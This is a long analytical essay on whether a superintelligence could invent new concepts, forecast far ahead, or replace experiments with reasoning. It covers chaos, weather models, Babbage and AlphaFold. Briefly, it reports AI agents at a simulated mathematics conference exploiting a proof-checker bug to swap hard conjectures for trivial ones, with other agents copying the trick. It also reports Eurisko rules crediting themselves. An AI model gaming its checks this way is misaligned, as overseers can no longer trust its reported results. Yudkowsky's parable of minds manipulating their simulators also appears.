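Under this definition, a system can therefore have a fixed objective and still be open-ended. AlphaGo practised against itself, so its opponent improved whenever it did, and the fixed goal of winning kept producing new problems. Stanley could reply that people supplied the rules and the test for who had won. Go also has a finite number of positions, so better strategies must eventually run out. Hughes and colleagues agree that AlphaGo is narrow, and that this kind of self-play can't discover new science by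 itself.

They think any superintelligence must be open-ended because it would outdo people at a wide range of tasks, and people accumulate knowledge and technology through open-ended invention. They don't expect training on a fixed dataset, however large, to give a system this ability, because producing something new for an observer means responding to what she has already seen.

This is a good argument that a superintelligence would have to invent things, but it doesn't explain how it would invent them. A system like AlphaGo would qualify as a superintelligence if someone found a "game" as broad as science, with a reliable way to tell who was winning.

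Hughes and colleagues think nobody has yet worked out how to steer an open-ended system toward an objective without making it less open-ended. In a field as broad as mathematics or proteins, such a system may spend its time on obscure theorems or useless molecules. If this problem stays unsolved, exploration and goal pursuit will compete in the fields where invention matters most.

### Concepts that nobody has yet

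The gambler could calculate the value of trying the new machine because she could list every payout rate it might have and knew that a dollar was good. In other words, she had a prior over hypotheses and a fixed utility. Many discoveries are made without either. Cao and Yang use "vocabulary gap" for the difficulty of inventing new concepts and keeping them available for reuse, and "verifier gap" for the difficulty of judging whether a new concept is worth keeping.

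They imagine showing five apples, seven chairs and three people to a model that has never seen any mathematics, and ask whether it would invent the concept of number. Ordinary Bayesian reasoning doesn't help with this, because it shifts probability among hypotheses already on a list, and no amount of evidence can raise the probability of one that isn't there.

Cao and Yang also give a formal test for whether a new concept is useful. It applies to a family of tasks and a limited search budget. The length of a task's solution is the length of the shortest one that the search can find within the budget, or infinity if it can't find any. A concept must meet two conditions:

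1. **It saves space overall.** The length of its definition, plus the total length of the solutions that can use it, is less than the total length of the solutions without it.
2. **It makes new solutions possible.** The search can now solve some tasks that it couldn't solve within the budget before.

Suppose 30 recipes in a cookbook need the same white sauce, which takes 40 words to explain. Writing it out every time takes 1,200 words. Defining "béchamel" once and then using the name takes 70. A cook who can keep only short recipes in mind may now come up with lasagne, whose recipe would have been too long before.

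The two conditions don't fit together well as written. If even one task was unsolvable without the concept, the total length without it is infinite, so any finite total is shorter and the first condition adds nothing. If a task is still unsolvable with the concept, both totals are infinite, and even an excellent concept fails the first condition. Comparing lengths only for tasks that were already solvable would fix this.

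A cook without the word "béchamel" could still write out in full any recipe that uses it, and with unlimited time and memory she could have reached lasagne. When a new concept can be defined in the old language, lacking a word for it limits search, and a larger budget of time and memory reduces that limit. AIXI has no such gap because its list already contains every computable environment. This partly supports Shapira, since a superintelligence that searched better than people should also find useful concepts sooner, but the formula doesn't show how much sooner.

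Genewein and colleagues discuss a stronger claim by their coauthor Alexander Lerchner, which they call the abstraction barrier. He argues that computation can't discover new basic concepts without an experiencing agent to connect symbols with the physical world. The group imagines training a modern model on as much text as today's models get, but with only the scientific knowledge from before Newton. They think it highly improbable that the model could reason its way to general relativity.

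They are probably right about that model, but people also needed more than old books to get from Newton to Einstein, which took over two centuries of new mathematics and experiments. A fairer test would let the model run experiments and build on its results. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether the barrier is real and suggest that getting past it may require systems that form concepts from raw sensor data and check them against the world.

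### Judging a discovery by standards that don't exist yet

Cao and Yang describe an easier and a harder version of the verifier gap. In the easier version, people know what success would be but have to wait to find out whether they have achieved it. For example, it can take years to learn whether a drug helps patients. In principle, an optimizer can deal with this delay by using early signs and correcting them when the real results arrive.

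In the harder version, no current test can measure a new concept's value. Cao and Yang's examples include entropy, information and the gene, which became valuable through theories and technologies that the concepts made possible. Compression progress rewards a concept for making sense of the agent's own experience, but it can't measure whether the concept will matter for problems the agent can't yet express.

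This is the best version of Stanley's case, but it combines two kinds of change. Eighteenth-century doctors couldn't measure a patient's blood pressure. When later doctors could, they gained a new standard for judging treatments, but they valued it because they still wanted patients to live longer. A fixed utility function can account for that kind of change, but not for someone who finds opera unbearable, keeps going to please a friend, and ends up caring about it for its own sake. She would now call those evenings well spent, though she would once have called them a waste.

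Most of Cao and Yang's scientific examples are closer to the blood pressure example. People came to value the concept of the gene partly because it helped them treat diseases and breed better crops, which they already wanted to do. Genewein and colleagues similarly distinguish science, where value often depends on predictive power and truth, from art, where it depends on a changing culture. The argument against a fixed utility is therefore stronger for art, and perhaps for morality, than for technology.

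An optimizer could also set aside resources for discoveries that it can't name in advance. A venture capital fund doesn't know which of its start-ups will succeed, but it can expect a few successes to pay for the rest. Similarly, a planner could notice that curiosity has often led to useful discoveries and reserve some resources for it. Cao and Yang recommend something like this, with a population of explorers that keeps apparently useless ideas long enough for their value to appear. But past success shows only that some odd ideas will be worth keeping. Somebody still has to choose which ones, and Stanley relies on a sense of what is interesting to make that choice.

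Letting a system revise its own standards has risks too. Cao and Yang describe Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat that could rewrite its own rules of thumb, including those for deciding what was worth pursuing. Some of the rules assigned themselves credit without contributing anything.

A fixed standard doesn't prevent this kind of cheating. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Paglieri and colleagues, in which AI agents tried to prove increasingly hard conjectures at a simulated mathematics conference. When the agents got stuck, they tried other approaches, and one discovered a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. Many others copied the trick, while some protested and eventually organized a boycott. Like the gambler, the agents that cheated were exploring to get a better score.

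### Search and creativity

Genewein and colleagues also discuss the view that exploration and optimization are parts of the same process. If intelligence is search, prediction is a search through hypotheses and planning is a search through possible courses of action. More computing power allows more search, which should mean more intelligence.

In practice, they say, progress comes more from assumptions that narrow the search than from brute force, but these assumptions can also rule out the answer. Someone who assumes that she lost her keys at home will search efficiently, but she'll never find them if they are on the bus. Stanley's complaint about objectives fits this account, because an objective also narrows a search and can rule out the answer in the same way.

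To ask whether a superintelligence would be creative, Genewein and colleagues use the philosopher Margaret Boden's three kinds of creativity:

- **Combinational:** putting familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way, as in a poetic image.
- **Exploratory:** finding something new within an existing set of rules or ideas, as in a new recipe within a known cuisine.
- **Transformative:** creating a new way of thinking, as in quantum theory or Cubism.

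AlphaGo's most famous move, the 37th of its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, surprised expert commentators, but AlphaGo was playing a game that people had invented. Genewein and colleagues say that AI achievements so far arguably show mostly combinational and exploratory creativity, and that transformative creativity may be the hallmark of superintelligence. They quote Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who proposed testing whether an AI with only the information Einstein had could come up with general relativity.

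Cao and Yang read Genewein and colleagues as identifying superintelligence with "super-creativity", but Genewein and colleagues only raise the idea as a question. A system could far outdo people at what Boden calls exploratory creativity, and be extremely useful or dangerous, without producing anything like Cubism.

### What the two sides still disagree about

Shapira is right that a good optimizer explores, and Stanley is right that exploring needs no destination. They could accept both points and still expect different things from a machine that has to decide what to investigate next. The machine could estimate how much each experiment would help with a goal and run the most promising one, or it could follow whatever looks interesting. Given the same budget, these policies can lead to different discoveries, so which one works better is a factual question.

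The answer probably depends on how far off the benefits of exploration are. An engineer choosing between two alloys for a bridge can list what a test might show and what she would do in each case, as the gambler can. In 1800, someone deciding whether to study electricity could not have listed radio among the benefits. Calculating the value of an experiment requires some idea of what its results would lead to, so the calculation becomes less reliable as those consequences become harder to foresee. Stanley's policy does better only where the calculation is a worse guide than a good sense of what is interesting.

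## How far ahead could any intelligence see?

Shapira and Stanley disagree about whether a cleverer mind could have foreseen the computer. In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined a mind that could easily have done so. It knew all the forces of nature and the position of every object, so it could calculate the future as surely as the past.

In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, Heninger and Johnson (2023) consider a mind that has unlimited memory and computing power but must obey the laws of physics. They conclude that it would still be bad at some predictions. People are bad at those predictions too, so the mind would have little room to outperform them, whereas in noughts and crosses there is little room because people can already play perfectly.

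Their main reason is chaos, the tendency of small errors to grow. Two other obstacles are calculations that have no shortcut and people who react to what the forecaster does.

### Why better measurements buy so little time

In a chaotic system, any error in the starting measurements grows exponentially. If it doubles every d days, then:

error after t days = starting error × 2^(t/d)

A forecast is useful until the error reaches the largest size anyone can tolerate, so:

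horizon = d × log2(largest tolerable error ÷ starting error)

Suppose errors double every two days, the starting temperature is off by 0.1 degrees, and a farmer can tolerate an error of 3.2 degrees. The error reaches that limit after five doublings, so the forecast is useful for ten days. A thermometer a thousand times as precise adds about ten doublings, or 20 days, since 2^10 is 1,024. Another 20 days would require a further thousandfold improvement.

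This is what Heninger and Johnson mean by "logarithmic returns". Measuring a position to within the width of an atom instead of a metre is ten billion times more precise, but in this example it extends the forecast by only about 66 days. Beyond that precision, quantum physics limits how accurately anyone can measure.

The formula has no term for the forecaster's intelligence. A superintelligence could design better instruments or extract more information from the same readings, but the added precision would extend its forecasts as little as it would extend ours.

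However, we can calculate the horizon from the formula only if we know the doubling time. The orbits of the planets are chaotic too, but errors in predicting them take millions of years to double, so astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead. Nobody knows the doubling time for politics or technology, or whether a single number could describe them. We therefore can't infer from chaos in the weather how far ahead a superintelligence could plan a business.

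### How far ahead can anyone forecast the weather?

Weather is the best-studied case, and it may be harder to predict than the formula implies. Errors in small features, such as a single thunderstorm, double faster than errors in large features and then spread to the large ones. Each improvement in precision may therefore extend the forecast by less than the last. If the first tenfold improvement adds five days, the next adds two and a half, and the gain keeps halving, the total gain can never exceed ten days. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz described this possibility in 1969, and it is what specialists mean by the "butterfly effect".

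By 2019, useful weather forecasts reached about ten days ahead, up from seven days thirty years earlier. Zhang, Sun and colleagues, in *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, estimated that cutting errors in the starting conditions to a tenth would add up to five days. They ran one of the best weather models several times, changing the starting conditions by a tenth of the current uncertainty. After 15 days, the forecasts differed from each other almost as much as the weather on random days from the same season. One run predicted slightly mild weather in northern Europe during what turned out to be a severe cold spell in early 2016.

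Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenged the two-week limit. They used GraphCast, a forecasting neural network trained on decades of past weather. For each of 732 starting times in 2020, they ran a forecast, compared it with the weather that followed, and calculated how changing each number in the starting conditions would have reduced the error. They then adjusted those numbers and repeated the process, gradually fitting the forecast to more days.

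This cut the error at ten days by an average of 86%, and it worked for every starting time. In a smaller set of 61 cases, which Vonich and Hakim fitted over 32 days, forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days. They argued that if some starting conditions lead to a month of accurate forecasts of the real weather, the large-scale atmosphere must be predictable at least that far ahead.

But they found those conditions by using the weather they were trying to forecast. Vonich and Hakim acknowledge that nobody knows how to find such conditions in time for a real forecast. They also gave the adjusted conditions to a different neural network, Pangu-Weather. Its error fell most at four days, but only by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. So part of the adjustment was compensating for GraphCast's own mistakes.

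Their follow-up study, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026), makes the result harder to interpret. They left the starting conditions alone and adjusted GraphCast itself, which reduced its error over ten days by 76%, almost as much as the 79% they got by adjusting the starting conditions. If either change produces nearly the same improvement, the improvement doesn't show that the new starting conditions are closer to the real state of the atmosphere.

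They then accepted a change to the starting conditions only if it also helped Pangu-Weather. With this restriction, the gain from changing the starting conditions alone fell from 79% to 31% for GraphCast and rose from 14% to 21% for Pangu-Weather. Vonich and Hakim now say they are less sure that their 30-day result shows a longer limit, because they can't tell how much of the improvement is real and how much is overfitting.

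Another reason to be careful with this kind of evidence is that AI weather models lack the butterfly effect, as Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*. They trace this to the training data, which leave out small, fast processes. The version of Pangu-Weather with one-day steps gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days. In the version with one-hour steps, errors grew more as they do in physics-based models, but forecasts were useful for only 2 days. The hourly version also has to run 24 times as often, so ordinary mistakes may accumulate faster. But Hassanzadeh and colleagues saw the same pattern in a much simpler simulated system when they gave neural networks more of the fine detail.

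A forecaster can therefore do better by ignoring details that it couldn't predict anyway. In *S2S-JEPA*, Dong and Mengaldo (2026) trained a model to predict only the slowly changing parts of the weather. Five to six weeks ahead, it beat the leading physics-based system on several measures. Heninger and Johnson point out that the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable even when its exact path isn't. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Paris on a particular day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. Statistical forecasts also fail, though, when the statistics change unpredictably.

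Two weeks is still the best-supported estimate of how far ahead day-to-day weather can be predicted, though it is less secure than it looked in 2019. Experts have also been wrong about what forecasters would need. Today's AI models forecast from about 40 years of records, whereas one earlier estimate, according to Hassanzadeh and colleagues, was that forecasting from past data alone would take about 10^30 years of them.

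### Calculations without shortcuts

Some systems are hard to predict even if you know their starting state perfectly. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if the only way to find out what it will do is to work through every step. The Moon's orbit is reducible, because an astronomer can calculate where the Moon will be in a hundred years without working out its position on every night in between.

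Wolfram's best-known example is Rule 30. It starts with a row of white squares and one black square in the middle. Each square in the next row gets its colour from the square above it and that square's two neighbours:

- If the upper-left square is white, the new square is black when either of the other two is black.
- If the upper-left square is black, the new square is black only when both of the others are white.

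Anyone can follow these rules with a pencil, but the middle column looks random. The only known way to find the colour of its millionth square is to work through the earlier rows. Nobody has proved that no shortcut exists, and in 2019 Wolfram offered a prize for settling the question.

If there is no shortcut for predicting a process, a superintelligence would have to work through the steps too, though it could do so faster. Weather models can simulate ten days in a few hours, so a lack of shortcuts doesn't prevent forecasting when the computer is faster than the thing it simulates. It matters more for systems like the world economy, where billions of people make decisions at once and no computer could imitate them all.

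The forecaster may also not need to calculate every step. In 2004 Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld showed that some irreducible systems become predictable when you group their squares into blocks and describe only the blocks. Similarly, an economist forecasting next year's inflation rate doesn't need to predict each person's purchases.

Planning also takes much more computing the further ahead it looks, because the possibilities multiply. A typical chess position allows about 35 moves, so a program that checks every sequence needs about 35 times as much computing to look one move further. A computer a thousand times as fast can look about two moves further in the same time, counting each player's moves separately. Good chess programs look much further ahead by skipping most of the bad moves.

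### People who react

Unlike storms, people change their behavior in response to forecasts about them. Suppose a football player tosses a coin to decide whether to aim a penalty left or right. A goalkeeper who has to commit before the kick will guess correctly half the time, and a superintelligence would do no better. If the player chose without a coin, the superintelligence would do better than the human goalkeeper, because people tend to fall into patterns when they try to be random.

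A public forecast can also change what it predicts. If a navigation app tells every driver that a road is clear, the road fills up. But in 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that a forecaster who knows how people will respond can sometimes find a prediction that stays correct after they hear it. The app could estimate how many drivers would switch to that road and announce the resulting travel time.

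Forecasting is harder when the opponent is forecasting too. Two equally capable planners can't both contain a complete simulation of the other, because each simulation would have to include the other one. Making both planners smarter doesn't remove this problem, so competing superintelligences may find each other as hard to predict as people find one another.

Heninger and Johnson think chaos in the brain probably makes some important human behaviour unpredictable, which would make people harder to manipulate. They have evidence that single neurons can behave chaotically, but say it is unclear how much this affects a whole brain. A LessWrong commenter, in *superintelligence is not omniscience*, accepted that chaos rules out forecasting a person's exact thoughts days ahead, but said it would be crazy to expect that anyway. A con artist can manipulate people by knowing which stories tend to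 work, without predicting their exact thoughts.

### Predicting how a life will go

In 2020, Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported the results of the Fragile Families Challenge, which tested how well researchers can predict what happens to individual people. The challenge used data from a study that had followed over 4,000 US families from a child's birth and recorded almost 13,000 variables by the time the child was nine. The 160 teams trained models on some of the families to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted, and then made predictions for other families.

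The usual score for such predictions is R². A score of 0 means the predictions are no better than guessing the average for everyone, and 1 means they are perfect. The best models scored about 0.2 for grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple model with only four variables did almost as well. The teams used very different methods but made large errors about the same children.

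This is good evidence that cleverer analysis of those records wouldn't have helped much, but weaker evidence that the children's lives were unpredictable. A survey can't include the teacher a child will meet at fourteen, and it may also miss things that are already true, such as a grandmother who pays the rent in bad months. Ian Lundberg and colleagues, who later interviewed 40 of the families, distinguished two kinds of error. One remains even with the best possible use of the available data, though better questions could reduce it. The other comes from learning imperfectly from a limited sample, and data from more families would reduce it.

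Later work has used much larger datasets and methods from language models. In 2023 Germans Savcisens and colleagues published life2vec, which treats a person's jobs, income and diagnoses as a sequence, much as a language model treats the words in a sentence. They trained it on Denmark's population registers. It predicted whether people aged 35 to 65 would die within four years and was right about 78% of the time in a group where half had died. That is better than earlier methods, but age and illness are already strong predictors of death, so the result isn't comparable with predicting an eviction. In 2025 Mark Verhagen and colleagues turned Dutch register data into written life stories that ordinary language models can read. This makes a better test possible, but it doesn't show how much the predictions would improve.

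### Which limits apply to every mind?

Errors in a superintelligence's predictions would grow exponentially, as they do in people's, and it couldn't predict a fair coin toss better than chance. It couldn't skip the steps of a process that has no shortcut. It also couldn't know a fact that left no trace in anything it could observe, so it would sometimes have to run an experiment to find out.

Other limits depend on equipment. A superintelligence with only today's weather stations would start its forecasts with today's measurement errors, or slightly smaller ones if it combined the readings better. It could escape this limit by building more stations, which takes time and money.

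Some limits apply only to people. Nobody can read 13,000 variables about each of 4,000 families, keep them all in mind, or recalculate a plan every second. People also see patterns in noise and become attached to their forecasts. Forecasting tournaments show that some people avoid these mistakes much better than others, so typical human judgement is not the best possible.

### Human planners with AI tools

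People can overcome some of their own limits by using machines. The computer scientists Barak and Edelman build their argument on this in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*. They think an AI that makes long-term plans should be compared with people who have AI tools for short-term tasks. They imagine two companies, one run entirely by AI and the other with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers.

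Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Predicting further ahead takes more skill and data, but it also runs into more uncertainty that no skill can remove.
2. Many real systems become unpredictable beyond some point. After that, the cleverest forecaster does no better than simple rules of thumb.
3. Superhuman intelligence is therefore most useful for work that someone can judge when it is finished, such as a piece of software or the design of a bridge.
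4. People can use AI for that work without giving it any long-term goals.
5. So an AI that plans over years would have no decisive advantage over people with such tools.

They accept that an AI could make long-term plans and surpass people in many technical and creative fields, but they doubt that plans too complicated for people to understand would be worth much. A chess player might sacrifice a queen because of thousands of calculated variations, but in business an unexpected event would probably make most such calculations irrelevant.

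Barak and Edelman cite the scores of Swedish men on a military entrance test as a sign that jobs with long horizons depend less on raw intelligence. The chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, while doctors scored about 1.2 above, although the executives earned three times as much. But in the same table, executives' scores rise with company size, from small to medium-sized to the largest, as we would expect if intelligence did help. In any case, we can infer little about a machine far outside the human range from differences of this size between people.

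The second step is the most important, and it is plausible for plans that extend over decades. But it gives no estimate of how far ahead events become unpredictable. If human planners can predict one year ahead in some business and the limit is three, a machine that can predict all three has a large advantage. The fifth step also requires AI tools to give people the same foresight. An AI adviser that can explain its forecast could do that, but only if the executive has time to listen and good reason to trust it.

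### Steering needs less foresight than forecasting

Few people who expect a superintelligence think it would know everything. Genewein and colleagues say it would not be omnipotent. The usual reply to arguments from chaos is that an agent that can act doesn't need to predict very far ahead.

Someone balancing a broom upright on their palm can't predict which way it will be leaning in ten seconds, but they can keep it up for much longer than that by moving their hand whenever it tips. They only have to see far enough ahead to make the next correction. If errors double every day, they grow 128-fold between weekly corrections but only about 3% between hourly ones. A machine that noticed problems sooner could therefore stay on course much better than a human organization, even if it forecast no better.

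Chaos can even help with steering, because small pushes have large effects. In the 1980s NASA used very little fuel to send an old spacecraft to a comet, by making small changes to its path through the combined gravity of the Earth, Moon and Sun.

A good planner can also avoid depending on things it can't predict. For example, people who put roofs on their houses don't need to know when it will rain. The LessWrong commenter made the general point in *superintelligence is not omniscience*, adding that having room to improve on humans is different from being omniscient.

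We can predict that a strong chess program will win without predicting its moves, because it has many ways to win and adjusts to whatever its opponent does. Shapira, in *Talking AI Doom with Dr. Claire Berlinski & Friends*, expects AI to win in the same way in the wider world. The comparison is imperfect because chess players can see the whole board and the rules never change. Backgammon is closer to real life because nobody can foresee the dice. A player who wins 55% of games will win a match of 101 games about 84% of the time, and a match of 1,001 games more than 99.9% of the time. A small advantage in each round is enough to make overall victory likely if there are many rounds and no single loss is fatal.

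Barak and Edelman could answer that people also use feedback to correct course, and that AI tools would help them do it faster. That is true where people can delegate the corrections, but if a company requires a human to approve each one, it can respond only as fast as that person, and a rival without this rule will respond sooner. The company can close the gap by dropping the rule, but its AI tools would then behave more like an AI executive.

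Feedback works only when an agent can tell whether things are getting better or worse while it can still act on that information. A company sees its sales every day. The robots in Lehman and Stanley's maze also got a score after every attempt, but it led them into a dead end. Someone trying to build an electronic computer in 1830 would have had even less guidance, because no measurement would have shown that studying the glow of electricity in thin gases was a step toward it. These replies therefore give much more support to Shapira's expectation that a superintelligence would beat people in contests with frequent feedback than to his claim that it could have skipped the vacuum tube.

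## Could better thinking replace experiments?

In their debate, Shapira and Stanley considered what would have happened if someone had set out to build a computer in 1844, about a century before engineers finished ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers. Stanley said that this person would have missed the curiosity-driven work behind vacuum tubes. Shapira said that a superintelligence could have built one without that work.

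To test intelligence alone, the thought experiment has to give the superintelligence only what someone could have read or observed in 1844. If it had today's textbooks, it could skip a century of experiments, but only because other people had already done them. An engineering graduate with the same books would also have an enormous head start.

### A computer in 1844

In 1823 Charles Babbage began work, with British government money, on a Difference Engine that would calculate mathematical tables by repeated addition. The government gave up on it in 1842 after spending about £17,000. By then Babbage had designed the more ambitious Analytical Engine, which would have taken instructions from punched cards and used earlier results to determine its next step. It would have been a general-purpose computer made of metal gears, but nobody built it.

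In the late 1840s Babbage designed a simpler machine, Difference Engine No. 2. London's Science Museum finished its calculating section in 1991, and it worked. The museum's engineers had to correct a few mistakes in the drawings. They used modern tools but made the parts no more precisely than Victorian workshops could, so neither the laws of physics nor the precision available at the time ruled the machine out. Babbage fell out with his chief engineer, lost his funding and kept changing his plans. The Swedish printer Georg Scheutz and his son Edvard, who had read about Babbage's first engine, had a small difference engine working by 1843.

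A superintelligence in the 1840s might have designed a computer that used relays instead of gears. By 1844, when Samuel Morse sent a telegraph message from Washington to Baltimore, inventors already had the relay, a switch that an electromagnet opens and closes. In 1941 Konrad Zuse built a programmable computer, the Z3, from about 2,000 relays. In 1844 people mostly lacked the idea. George Boole published his algebra of logic in 1847, and Claude Shannon didn't show that relay circuits could carry it out until 1937. Neither man needed a new experiment, so a much better thinker could plausibly have worked this out decades earlier. Making thousands of reliable relays would still have taken a lot of trial and error.

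This is Shapira's best case, but the Z3 used relays with moving parts rather than electronics. It took almost a second to add two numbers, while ENIAC could do 5,000 additions a second. ENIAC's vacuum tubes depended on facts nobody knew in 1844. In the early 1880s Thomas Edison was trying to find out why his light bulbs blackened when he noticed that a current could cross the vacuum from the hot filament. J. J. Thomson identified the electron in 1897. John Ambrose Fleming used Edison's effect to detect radio signals in 1904, and two years later Lee de Forest added the third electrode that made it possible to amplify them.

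A superintelligence could have guessed some of this. Michael Faraday's experiments in the 1830s measured how much of a substance a given amount of electricity releases, and the results suggest that charge comes in fixed units. Hermann von Helmholtz made that argument prominently in 1881, from much the same facts. But knowing that charge comes in units isn't enough to work out how hot to make a filament or how good a vacuum has to be. The superintelligence would have had to build pumps and bulbs and measure what happened. It could have chosen those experiments far better than Edison did, since he wasn't looking for a switch.

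A superintelligence in 1844 could therefore probably have done more than Stanley allows and built a slow computer without any new physics. To build a fast electronic one, it would have needed a laboratory and probably years of work, which is more than Shapira suggests. But the relay was itself a stepping stone that came from work on electromagnets and telegraphs, so the same mind in 1744 would have had much less to work with.

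### What can a falling apple reveal?

Yudkowsky thinks people badly underestimate how much a mind could infer from what it has already seen. *That Alien Message* (Yudkowsky, 2008) imagines a world where the average IQ is 140 and stars begin to flicker, one per second, in a pattern of bright and dim. After about six weeks, astronomers have recorded 4,194,304 bits, about as much data as a small digital photo. Scientists spend ten years on it and work out that it may be a picture of objects in a space with five dimensions. More pictures arrive, and by the fifth, the scientists can predict almost exactly what they will see.

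The senders turn out to be rather dim aliens who are running humanity as a simulation and think far more slowly than people. Humans learn the aliens' psychology, get onto their internet and trick one of them into mixing some vials, all in three days of the aliens' time.

The aliens stand for us and the humans for a superintelligence. Yudkowsky concludes that Einstein came nowhere near using his observations efficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would have general relativity "under direct consideration" by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis.

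He accepts that one bit of data can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. But that limit still allows someone to learn a lot from little data. If the laws of physics could be written out in 10,000 bits, then 10,000 perfectly chosen bits of evidence would be enough to pick them out from every alternative of the same length. The first picture in the story contains about 400 times as many bits.

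But bits from a webcam aren't perfectly chosen. A computational physicist who writes as titotal made this the main point of a reply, *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023). The first few frames might show that there are solid objects, that space has three dimensions and that the apple is accelerating. After that, each new frame mostly repeats the last and adds little information.

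A falling apple also reveals very little about what causes gravity. Newton's law says that all masses attract each other, but two apples falling side by side don't visibly move toward each other. If they each weigh 100 grams and start half a metre apart, the attraction would move each of them by about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds. (titotal's figure is ten times smaller because of an arithmetic error.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder than the other apple pulls on it. A mind that had seen only the video could explain it more simply by supposing that the ground pulls on everything, or that the camera is in an accelerating spaceship.

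Henry Cavendish had to build a balance with lead balls of about 160 kilograms, and shield it from draughts, to measure the attraction between objects in a laboratory in 1798. Astronomers needed precise records of Mercury's orbit and photographs of stars during an eclipse to tell Einstein's theory from Newton's. At the end of the essay, titotal reveals that its two pictures, of an apple and some grass, came from computer graphics programs that contained neither theory, so anyone who deduced general relativity from them would have been wrong about the world that produced them.

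A commenter on titotal's post objected that Newton's and Einstein's theories make the same predictions about apples, so an apple can't be evidence for Newton's over Einstein's. The commenter added that a mind fluent in curved geometry might find Einstein's theory about as simple as Newton's. titotal granted that relativity looks natural to someone who already has the physics Einstein had, including Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism, but replied that three frames of an apple don't contain that physics.

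Yudkowsky's exact wording is easier to defend, because he says only that relativity would be among the hypotheses. But that is a weak claim, since AIXI includes every computable hypothesis before it sees any data. To use a theory, a mind has to give it enough probability to make it worth acting on or testing. Yudkowsky also hedges by saying he would bet, though not at extreme odds, that even a superintelligence will never come close to using its observations with full efficiency.

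The apple example is artificial, as titotal says, since a real AI could look up relativity on Wikipedia. But it still shows that a large amount of data isn't necessarily relevant data. People often get relevant data only by building something that isolates the one effect they care about.

### Calculating instead of measuring

Once the laws are known, a superintelligence might calculate what an experiment would show instead of running it. titotal, who works on calculations of this kind, thinks simulating matter often takes too much computation for this to be possible. Physicists have known the basic equation for electrons in a solid for a century, but each electron affects all the others, so an exact calculation has to cover every combination of their positions.

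If we divide space into ten steps in each direction, each electron in a small piece of salt crystal with 28 electrons has 1,000 possible positions. Together, the electrons have 1,000^28, or 10^84, combinations of positions, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Physicists use approximations instead. In titotal's example, a rough method takes one minute for 100 electrons and about 16 hours for 1,000. A more accurate method takes 100 minutes for 100 electrons and about two years for 1,000. Even that method is off by 8% when it predicts diamond's band gap, a property that determines, for example, the colour of an LED. Researchers therefore use simulation mainly as a filter. They run a quick calculation on thousands of materials, a more accurate one on those that pass, and then make the last few in a laboratory.

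Nobody has shown that these are the best approximations possible, and protein folding is a good reason not to assume they are. A protein is a chain that folds into a particular shape, and simulating every atom as it folds is far too slow for most proteins. Yudkowsky has said that critics used to doubt whether even a superintelligence could predict the shapes, and that he hears this less since AlphaFold.

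AlphaFold is a neural network from DeepMind that predicts a protein's shape from the sequence of its building blocks. It uses patterns in known proteins instead of simulating the folding. For example, if two parts of a protein touch, a mutation in one often goes with a matching mutation in the other, so comparing related proteins gives clues about which parts are close together. In a 2020 test, many of its predictions were about as accurate as laboratory measurements. DeepMind has since published predictions for about 200 million proteins, while experimenters had worked out fewer than 200,000 structures in the previous half century, often spending months on each.

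AlphaFold has replaced a huge number of experiments, but it learned from roughly 170,000 protein structures measured in laboratories. The 2020 test also relied on experimenters, who had just measured the shapes and not yet published them. AlphaFold is strong evidence that a system too complicated to simulate can sometimes be predicted, but weak evidence that a mind could have predicted the shapes from physics alone. It also covers only one question about proteins, and titotal points out that designing a working molecular machine would require predicting how its parts interact with everything around them.

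Protein design shows more directly how prediction can reduce the number of experiments. In Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, two of the company's models designed proteins to stick to 15 chosen targets, with little human help after the first prompt. In laboratory tests, more than 20% of the designs worked. If each design had an independent 20% chance of working, testing ten would give an 89% chance of at least one success. If each had a 1% chance, reaching the same 89% would take about 220 tests. But success rates ranged from 90% on one target to zero on another, so researchers still had to test the designs to find out which ones worked.

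### Claude and the jumbo phages

In September 2026 Anthropic claimed that its AI model Claude had found something new in biology "with only high-level direction from our scientists" (*Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*, 2026). About 950 copies of Claude spent 21 hours searching DNA databases for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. They collected over 200,000 candidate genes and picked about twenty for closer study. In viruses that infect bacteria, one copy found regularly repeating DNA next to a reverse transcriptase gene. The layout resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool.

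Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, says his group already knew about this system. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), he first came across the enzymes in 2022, in large viruses called jumbo phages. His group has studied them for four years and used Claude for the last three, giving it key unpublished findings that included drafts of his dissertation and of a paper about the system. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any users' conversations, that its biologists cannot see those conversations, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system.

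Mestre told CNN that he could not prove Anthropic took his work, in a report carried by Scripps News as *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. He thinks it's likelier that the search involved more existing knowledge and human guidance than the company's wording suggests. His work may also have reached Anthropic through a public source, since a company he once advised applied in 2023 for a patent that covers the enzymes. Until Anthropic publishes its prompts and a fuller record of the search, outsiders can't tell how much Claude worked out for itself.

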